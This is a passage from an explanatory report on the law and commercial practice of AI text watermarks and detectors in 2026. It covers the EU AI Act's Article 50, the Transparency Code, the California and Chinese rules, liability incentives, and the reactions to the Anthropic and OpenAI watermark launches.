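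No comparable evidence shows that AI companies agreed to hold back watermarks. Google went ahead with watermarking on its own in 2024, which would have been odd under such an agreement. The smog case is more useful as a warning about what cooperation on safety could become. If the leading AI companies agreed that none would give teachers a detector until all thought it was ready, they could describe this as caution, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

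Independent suppliers also provide partial protection in AI. Academic researchers have published text watermarks, style detectors can check text from any chatbot, and outside testers publish scores for models whose makers don't. But outsiders can only show that watermarking works, because nobody outside OpenAI can add a watermark to ChatGPT's word choices the way an outside company could bolt an exhaust device onto a finished car.

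### What may rivals agree to?

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing deals, almost automatically. They usually judge technical standards more leniently, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. SynthID's partners and C2PA's members probably face fairly low antitrust risk, because a company that uses the standard can still compete on everything else and can adopt stronger protections at any time. The agreement in the smog case, however, allegedly limited how fast any company could improve.

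A promise by every major chatbot maker to stop selling unmarked text would be riskier, even though its purpose is the opposite of the carmakers'. The companies couldn't defend it just by saying it would benefit the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The companies would need to argue that the agreement improved competition, for instance by giving buyers better information about what they were reading. How a court would rule is uncertain.

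The antitrust risk is greatest for the kind of agreement needed to solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which the companies punish any member that breaks its word, perhaps by fining it or excluding it from a shared service. An antitrust lawyer would advise against privately penalizing a rival for selling what its customers want. The companies can reduce the legal risk by publishing the standard, letting each firm decide when to adopt it, and keeping prices and launch plans out of the discussion, but such an agreement is also easy to leave.

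Antitrust law doesn't excuse a company that decides on its own to withhold a tool. OpenAI could have switched on its watermark in 2023 without its rivals' consent. Companies that want a binding rule for everyone can jointly lobby a legislature for one, including penalties they couldn't safely impose on each other. US antitrust law generally protects such lobbying, even by competitors who would benefit from the result.

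## What can the law require, and what does it miss?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI systems in the EU to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems generate, a rule that rival companies couldn't safely impose on each other. The Act requires less for misuse classifiers and evaluations, where most of a company's duties are to describe what it does.

### What companies must mark

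The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The feasibility limit affects how well the mark has to work, but it doesn't generally excuse a company from marking at all. OpenAI's 2024 objection that determined users could remove its watermark would therefore be a poor defence today. The law professor Lilian Edwards discusses a similar case in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, written after a developer released a tool for stripping Claude's watermark. Edwards (2026) doubts that the tool puts Anthropic in breach, because the law requires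 only what is feasible.

Because the law ties the standard to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, a company that develops a much better watermark and keeps it secret does not raise the standard it has to meet. Published methods such as SynthID-Text raise the standard for everyone.

The Act applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives open-source systems no exemption from Article 50. Private individuals have no duty to disclose that they used AI. A student who submits a generated essay may break her school's rules but not Article 50, so a teacher has to rely on the provider's watermark.

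Providers needn't mark text if the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give examples, which Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also excludes source code.

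| What the chatbot does | Must the provider mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Writes an essay | Yes |
| Summarises a text | Yes |
| Translates a text | Yes |
| Rewrites a text, changing its style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Corrects spelling and grammar | No |
| Polishes the wording slightly | No |
| Writes source code | No |

The AI Act entered into force in 2024, but Article 50 has applied only since 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. Systems launched on or after 2 August got no extra time. Four months was a short delay for a small company that had to find a watermark, but OpenAI already had a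 prototype in 2022.

### Could a company just pay the fine?

National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The EU AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a company earns €40 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, and marking its text there would reduce its EU revenue by 15%, or €1.5 billion a year. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, so if that were the only penalty, the company might prefer to leave its text unmarked. But under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can also order it to comply and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, which comes to as much as €2 billion over a year. The AI Office can also take the system off the European market.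 Penalties have to be proportionate, though, so a company may expect to pay far less than the maximum.

When a company withholds a safety tool, the AI Office's powers to investigate may matter more than its fines. If the office suspects a breach, its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy internal documents and question staff. They can also order the company to preserve records and explain how its systems work. The public learned about OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users from documents that reached a newspaper. An inspector could demand a survey like that if it bore on a suspected breach. But the AI Office can use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act. It publishes the main content of its decisions but keeps its internal documents and companies' confidential information private.

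### What the Transparency Code adds

Article 50(2) lets providers choose the technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which companies can choose to sign, is more specific. Independent experts led by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June.

Companies that sign the part on marking must generally put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video, and on text inside files such as PDFs. Text in a chat window or on a web page can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words, needs no watermark.

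Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers, according to Uuk. Another reason for a threshold is that watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. In the earlier example with one free choice in five, a detector finds only about 16% of marked passages at 200 tokens. The drafters acknowledge that the watermark may be less reliable in shorter texts but require it anyway. Their threshold covers most school essays but excludes many emails, product reviews and social media posts, some of which people would like to check.

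The Code's rules on detectors are probably its most demanding for a company that fears losing students. Signatories must offer a free detector to the public if the public may see their systems' output. They may restrict a text detector to verified experts because its results can mislead, but those experts include educational organisations, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. All must get free access with no limit on the number of checks. A university can therefore insist on access that a company might never have offered voluntarily. The company still decides how to verify applicants, so it could slow them down with paperwork. It must lift the restriction once more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date for this.

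Signatories also may retire a detector only if they replace it with one that works at least as well and recognises older marks. A company that closes down must give its detector to the authorities. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to provide a way for different companies' detectors to work together, according to Orrick. That could spare a teacher from trying each company's detector in turn.

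Signing the Code of Practice doesn't prove that a company complies with the law, and the Digital Omnibus notes that such codes give no presumption of conformity. The main benefit of signing is an easier relationship with regulators. The European Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and may get more requests for information.

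About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266, of which 103 had signed the part on marking and detection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral were among them. xAI, Amazon, Apple and DeepSeek were not on the list, though they may not have formally refused. Article 50(2) applies to them regardless, but they have not promised to give universities a detector.

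### Does the EU rule ask for the wrong things?

Edwards doubts the value of such labelling rules. She expects ordinary people to accept the marks, unscrupulous people to evade them, and others to switch to services that don't add them. She also points to the "hopeless history" of laws that required labels on spam. That comparison is useful but inexact, because spammers had to label their own messages, while a chatbot's provider adds the watermark. Users have to do something to avoid it, and lazy cheats may not bother.

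The Code could also hold back better technology by favouring today's methods. Companies can replace the required combination of marks only if they can prove that the alternative works at least as well. No recognised benchmarks exist yet, so for now companies can use their own documented tests, which regulators may review. This leaves room for new methods, though a small company may find it safer to copy an established one.

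Another complaint is that watermarks end up on text people wrote themselves. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that Claude marks its grammar corrections even though the law exempts them. Meanwhile, a publisher can print a wholly AI-written article without a visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. But the publisher is excused only from telling readers directly, and the article still carries the provider's invisible watermark.

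Claude may lawfully mark proofread text, since the exemption only removes the duty to mark it. Edwards adds that a ban on marking anything but fully generated text would make the rule of little use. If proofreading switched the watermark off, a cheat could also avoid it by generating an essay with one chatbot and asking another to proofread it.

The harm to people who only want their grammar checked is probably small. Suppose a student writes a 500-word essay, about 670 tokens, and a chatbot corrects 30 of them and copies the rest. Even if each correction were a free choice between two tokens, Aaronson's scheme would raise the essay's score by an average of only 15, compared with a standard deviation of about 26. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of essays written without a chatbot would flag roughly 4% of these, and a university should know about that increase. The risk of being flagged is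 much higher for rewritten or translated text, which the law doesn't exempt.

Open-weight models are a larger gap. The duty applies to providers of AI systems, so if a developer publishes only a model's weights, the duty falls on whoever builds a chatbot or an app from them. The Code encourages model developers to build in a watermark but doesn't require it, and no regulator is likely to notice if someone running the model at home leaves it out. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models in its comments on the Code's second draft. Stronger requirements would help with apps built by people who don't think about watermarks, but would do less to stop people who want unmarked text, because anyone who has the weights can modify the model.

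A company could also choose a weak watermark and report its weakness honestly. The Code requires companies to assess how accurately they can detect their marks and how that accuracy changes with a text's length and subject, but the requirements Orrick summarises include no minimum detection rate. Regulators could compare a company's watermark with SynthID-Text, which is public. If the watermark performed much worse on the same kinds of text, the company would struggle to call it state of the art. But regulators would have to run such comparisons instead of accepting the company's own figures.

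### How California and China differ

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. These companies must put hidden provenance information in their output, let users add a visible label, and give the public a free tool for checking whether content came from their systems. Each violation can bring a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a separate violation.

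Edwards describes California's Act as covering text, but its requirements for marking and checking list only images, video and audio. A company can therefore comply fully and leave every chatbot answer unmarked. The 2023 White House commitments have the same gap. The Act is stronger than the EU's Code in one respect, because it legally requires a free public detector, whereas under the Code only companies that choose to sign promise one.

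From 2027, California will also require large online platforms to preserve provenance data where technically feasible. The requirement gives AI companies more reason to add metadata to their images.

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover text. Providers must generally add a visible notice to AI-generated content and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that is or may be AI-generated. Users can ask for a version without the visible notice, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. A student can easily delete a visible notice, and copying the text removes the metadata. China's rules therefore inform honest readers better than the EU's do, because reading a notice doesn't require a detector, but they do less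 to expose someone who is hiding their use of AI.

### Which laws cover classifiers and evaluations?

The closest thing to a legal duty to use a misuse classifier is a ban that the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer an AI system in the EU that can foreseeably make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's explanatory notes list filters, content classification and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark text.

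This ban addresses two problems that arose with classifiers in the Raine case. A company must correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so it can't run a classifier and ignore what it flags. It must also guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it can't avoid the ban by not looking for misuse. But the ban covers only these kinds of sexual material, not a chatbot's conversations about suicide or violence.

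SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, has required operators since January 2026 to maintain a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. The law lets companies decide how sensitive their classifiers are. A company could also dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

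Laws on the most capable models focus on disclosure. The main ones are California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code, separate from the Transparency Code, to meet the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models.

| Rules | What the public gets | What regulators get |
|---|---|---|
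| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model | Reports of critical incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Full frameworks, reports on evaluations, and reports of serious incidents |

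These laws would have helped with some of the cases described earlier. Google broke a voluntary pledge when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its report no later than the release. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers. Leaks and former employees have supplied much of the evidence about withheld tools, so protecting employees could reveal more than the published reports do.

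However, SB 53's penalties are much smaller than the EU's, at up to $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, and would probably worry more about being caught in a false statement.

None of these laws requires a company to publish a misuse classifier, the thresholds it uses or the questions in its safety tests. They also don't require a company to disclose that it has built a safety tool and decided not to use it. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must explain why to the extent those concerns allow.

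The laws focus on severe harms, so they exclude much of what companies have reportedly withheld. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition wouldn't cover OpenAI's research on jobs or a test showing that a chatbot flatters its users. A study like Meta's Mercury could also stay private, even if it found that a product made millions of people slightly more depressed.

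The American duties may not last, because some politicians want federal law to override state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which could end their disclosure duties unless Congress replaced them. An override would change little for text watermarks, because California's Act doesn't require them.

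### Would liability work better?

A legislature has to know which safety tool it wants before it can require one. Liability instead makes a company pay for harm and lets the company choose how to prevent it. This could reward a company for using a classifier that no regulator had thought of. But liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems, if its findings could later help someone sue it.

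Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product has a serious fault, which would cause harm worth 100. The company can spend 1 on a test that always finds the fault if there is one, and 10 on fixing it. Testing and fixing therefore cost an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 and prevent an average of 20 in harm, so society is better off if the company tests. Whether the company wants to test depends on the legal rule.

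| What the company has to pay for | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm, whether or not it knew of the fault | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Only harm from faults it knew about | 0 | 3 | No |
| All harm, but only a tenth of victims win their cases | 2 | 3 | No |

Real law mixes these rules. In an American negligence case, a company can be liable for a danger it should have known about, even if it didn't. But proof that it knew makes the case much easier for the plaintiff to win and can lead to punitive damages. The Raine family's lawyers rely heavily on the scores from OpenAI's classifier. If OpenAI had never run one, the lawyers would still have Adam's conversations, but no flags to cite as evidence that the company knew.

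The EU's new Product Liability Directive reduces the legal advantage a company gains from not knowing about its product's defects. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though some countries may disallow this defence. Saying that it never looked isn't enough. If a company refuses to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, which makes it relevant to a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

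Liability is a poor way to get companies to watermark text. A teacher who grades an AI-generated essay has been deceived and has lost some time, but a court would not normally award damages for either. The total harm to education may be large, but it consists of millions of losses too small to sue over.

A watermark could increase a company's legal risk. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write letters that trick a pensioner out of her savings. A watermark could help her lawyers show which company's model wrote the letters, which she might otherwise be unable to prove, though they would still have to persuade a court that the company was at fault. If liability were the only incentive, a company might prefer its text to be untraceable. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act avoids this problem by requiring companies to mark their text whether or not the mark helps them in court.

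Lawmakers could do something similar for evaluations by requiring a basic set of tests, so that no company gains by staying ignorant. They could also protect companies that look for faults and fix them. American courts already have a rule that generally stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence. Under this rule, OpenAI could add parental controls after Adam Raine's death with less fear that a jury would treat them as an admission of fault. Extending that protection to test results would be riskier, because a company could use it to hide a fault that it found and did not fix. A narrower version would protect only results that the company promptly reported to a regulator and acted on.

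## What happened when text watermarks were switched on in 2026?

In the second week of August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, saying it didn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". OpenAI announced a narrower launch on 5 October. It would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, for users in the EU. Developers using its models through the API could switch the watermark on anywhere.

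### Marking everywhere or only in Europe

The headline of Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) overstated the law's reach, since the AI Act doesn't cover text that never reaches the EU. But Anthropic could plausibly find it hard to limit the watermark to the EU. A company can usually tell roughly where someone is when they use its own app, but many people use Claude through other businesses' products, and Anthropic may not know where those people are. According to its help page, Anthropic applies the watermark at the level of the model, so the text carries it whichever product it comes from, including the versions of Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell through their cloud services.

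OpenAI avoided the problem by marking text only in its own products and letting developers decide whether to mark text in theirs. This probably lets more unmarked text through. A developer who builds a writing app on OpenAI's models and offers it in Europe may be legally required to mark the text, but has to know this and act on it. The 2025 audit of image generators found that many such products left their output unmarked. A student in Paris might also get unmarked text from ChatGPT by routing her connection through New York.

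Either company could still change where it watermarks text. Anthropic says it is evaluating other approaches, so it may one day mark text only in Europe. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), reported that OpenAI's watermark would reach only EU users "at first", which suggests a wider launch later.

Anthropic took the larger commercial risk. All its customers could expect to get watermarked text while ChatGPT's was still unmarked, and OpenAI then had almost two months to watch how those customers reacted.

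### Where other companies stood at the December deadline

Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. Google had little to change because it had marked Gemini's text since 2024. Shortly before the EU finished its Transparency Code in June 2026, the blogger mvidmar described Google as the only company with a text watermark in a live product. By November, Anthropic had added the watermark to some older models, but text from one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not carry a reliable mark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples words.

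| Company | Does its chatbot's text carry a watermark? | Who can test the text? | Signed the Transparency Code by 18 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, since 2024 | Approved applicants | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, worldwide on supported models | Eligible organisations | Yes |
| OpenAI | In the EU, in stages; opt-in for developers | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Yes |
| Mistral | Published a watermark design in December; use unclear | Unclear | Yes |
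| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The last four companies are hard to classify because, without the key, outsiders can't easily tell whether a chatbot's text is watermarked. A company that says nothing may be complying with the law or ignoring it, and a regulator may have to request documents to find out which.

A Chinese developer can also follow its own country's rules and still fall short of the EU's, because China doesn't require a watermark.

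Elon Musk's social network X adds a visible "Made with AI" label to posts it considers machine-made or altered. The label doesn't show whether text from xAI's chatbot, Grok, carries a watermark.

### Did Claude's customers leave?

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, dozens of people wrote on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that Business Insider spoke to four customers who said they had cancelled, some of whom provided confirmations. A fuller Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), names five customers. One of them, a software engineer in Montenegro, had left in July because he thought the service had got worse and rivals were stronger. He said the watermark confirmed his decision.

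The others gave reasons that had little to do with school essays:

- A man who works in public policy feared that the mark would remain even if Claude had only translated his own writing, checked its spelling or corrected its citations.
- A Czech freelance developer worried that a mark in his code could lead to disputes over who had made it, or trigger penalty clauses in his contracts.
- A consultant in the US state of Georgia objected to a mark on business documents that he had written himself and asked Claude to edit.
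- The founder of a digital agency said the change had deepened his worry about depending on one supplier that could alter the terms at any time.

Much of what freelancers feared was unlikely to happen soon. Light proofreading leaves few marked words, code usually carries a weaker mark than prose, and their clients had no detector. But the mark stays in a document after delivery, and Anthropic plans to let more people use its detector, so a client might be able to test today's work in two years.

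Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* (2026) cites a Business Insider report in which some customers admitted they didn't want AI text detected by clients or teachers who expected human work. Others on X objected on principle, including one who asked why someone outside the EU should have to watermark work made with a paid subscription.

Technology writer John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), considers it unacceptable for a writing tool to sacrifice any clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. Evidence from Google's trial contradicts the idea that watermarking makes prose worse, at least for the kind of watermark Claude uses. His objection still matters commercially if customers believe it.

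The policy worker said they were moving to Grok and the coding tool Cursor, and the Czech developer said they had started looking at Chinese AI services. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor the Chinese company DeepSeek had signed the Transparency Code by November. OpenAI asked about this kind of switching in 2023, but two customers are too few to show how common it is.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. Gizmodo wrote that the reported cancellations might be a "blip" or even less, because people on X often say they are leaving an AI company. Some who said so in August also blamed an unrelated newspaper article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive.

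Both the posts and Anthropic's statement could be accurate. Suppose a chatbot has a million subscribers and 5% of them cancel in a normal month, which is about 8,300 every five days. If 50 people announce that they are leaving over a watermark, and there are ten cancellations for every announcement, the five-day number rises by 500, or 6%. Cancellations could easily vary that much from week to week. But if 3% of all subscribers left at once, the company would see more than four times the usual number. So Anthropic's statement, if true, rules out a large, sudden loss of subscribers but not a small one.

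The public evidence is weaker than Monash Lens suggested when it reported that "many" users had cancelled. It consists of dozens of posts, a few interviews and a company's statement about its own customers, all from the first week. No public figures yet isolate the effect of either launch on subscriptions or use over a longer period.

### Was the 2023 survey wrong?

In 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI that they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival didn't. Some were probably exaggerating, since threatening to leave a product is easier than moving one's work elsewhere. Anthropic's August figures can't show how many, because Claude's customers faced a different situation and Anthropic measured something else.

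OpenAI's survey asked about using ChatGPT less, and subscription cancellations can miss that kind of change. A student who starts writing her essays with another chatbot but keeps Claude for programming uses Claude less without cancelling, and a free user has no subscription to cancel. Anthropic would need to look at messages per user, and preferably at the kinds of work people brought to Claude, to detect a drop in use.

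Many customers were also reacting to a planned watermark. On 14 August, Anthropic wrote that "future" Claude models would contain it, although 凤凰网 reported that marking had applied to supported models since 2 August. Most of the models people were using then had come out before 2 August and got their watermark later, if at all, so customers who disliked the idea could wait and see.

Rivals mattered too. In August, an annoyed customer could switch to ChatGPT and get unmarked text, much as the survey had assumed. But Anthropic told its customers that other major developers had signed the same code and would also add watermarks. Customers who believed this had less reason to switch, because they might soon have had to switch again.

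The largest difference is probably that Anthropic had not yet released a detector when it announced the watermark, and said only that a detection service was coming soon. Customers could therefore keep using Claude with little immediate risk that a teacher or client would test their work. The users who answered OpenAI's survey may have imagined something more threatening, since most of them associated detection with false accusations of cheating.

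The August evidence therefore fits Google's earlier experience. A company can watermark its text and lose few customers in the short run if hardly anyone can check for the watermark. This is very weak evidence of how many customers would leave if every school had a working detector.

OpenAI's European launch offers a better test than Anthropic's, because people elsewhere still get unmarked text from the same product. Suppose weekly use among students falls by 5% in the EU after the launch and by 2% elsewhere. If use in the two regions had previously moved together, the watermark may explain the extra three percentage points. OpenAI has the data to make this comparison. But a small difference could mean either that Europeans didn't mind the watermark or that they didn't know about it.

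### Who can test a text?

Anthropic's detector was still in "private preview" in November. Regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access through an online form. So can businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. This is narrower than the free service 凤凰网 described in August, which would let users and third parties check text themselves. Anthropic says it will widen access over time.

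OpenAI and Google also make people apply. When asked about text in August, OpenAI said that wider coverage for its public checker was a goal.

None of the three lets an ordinary reader test a product review or an employer test a job application. A teacher would presumably need her school to apply for access to Anthropic's detector, and perhaps to the other two.

On the day of the December deadline, the Hungarian journalist Gábor (2026) announced the end of trickery with AI in the headline of *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*. But Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported for EUobserver that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. Scott Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the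 public had no effective detection tools.

### The arguments over closed detectors

The companies' main argument is that people will trust a detector too much, even though it wrongly flags some human writing and misses some watermarks. OpenAI had the same worry about its 2023 classifier. Fact-checking organisations are more likely than social media users to know what a result means.

A public detector would also help cheaters reword an essay until the watermark disappeared. Limiting each person to a few checks a day would stop someone from probing the detector thousands of times, but a student might need only two or three. She could also reword her essay without a detector, so keeping it private only makes her less sure that the changes worked.

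Critics reply that a mark people can't read does little for them. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". In her example, someone receives a marked picture in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark, even though the provider has technically complied with the law. Her argument is stronger for text than for pictures, because the recipient can try the public checkers that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for image files but has no equivalent for a suspicious message.

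A study for the European Commission (2026) supports part of each side's case. It lists accessibility among five requirements for marking text and defines it as how easily people can verify a mark and correctly interpret the result. A detector closed to the public makes marks harder to verify, but people could misinterpret the results of an open one, especially if it gave only a yes or no.

The concern about false accusations also doesn't match who can use the detectors. A university can expel a student whose work is wrongly flagged, yet educational organisations are eligible for Anthropic's detector, and the Transparency Code requires signatories to give them access. Ordinary readers have no access, though a reader who wrongly decides that a restaurant review came from a chatbot does much less damage. The best defence of this arrangement is that a university can train its staff and give students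 a hearing, but neither company can be sure that it will.

Restricting access to a watermark detector doesn't stop people from accusing others of using AI. A teacher without access can paste an essay into software that guesses from its style whether AI wrote it. That software's error rate depends more on how the student writes than a watermark detector's does. If she would otherwise have used a watermark detector with a known, low false-positive rate, the restriction may lead to more false accusations. This argument is weaker when the student used a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text, because a watermark detector would find nothing.

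Some of Anthropic's customers would benefit from wider access to the detector. Axios gave the example of a communications team that has Claude tidy, translate or format a press release that people drafted. The team might want to know whether the result would test positive before sending it to journalists, who may be eligible to use the detector. The consultant in Georgia had the same problem with his clients' documents. With a detector, both might have found that lightly edited text did not test positive.

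### Has withholding moved from the mark to the detector?

By the end of 2026, Google and Anthropic were watermarking text worldwide and OpenAI had announced that it would do so in Europe, but the public still couldn't check text for the watermarks. Newspapers and universities can now apply for a detector, which they couldn't do in 2024.

The motive for restricting detectors is less clear than the motive for shelving the ChatGPT watermark. Aaronson regrets the lack of public tools, but in his published remarks to EUobserver he doesn't blame commercial fears, and no leaked survey shows what companies expect to lose if teachers can check for watermarks. The stated reasons, errors and evasion, are also better this time, because they are real problems for a public detector but were poor reasons for leaving text unmarked.

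The best test of those reasons will be how the companies treat schools, which have an obvious use for a text detector and are the users most likely to drive away a chatbot company's customers with it. If Anthropic and OpenAI approve most schools within weeks, caution about untrained users is a good explanation for keeping the public out. If researchers get access quickly while schools wait for months, fear of losing customers becomes a more likely explanation. The companies could settle much of the question by publishing how many schools have applied, how many they have approved and how long each one waited.
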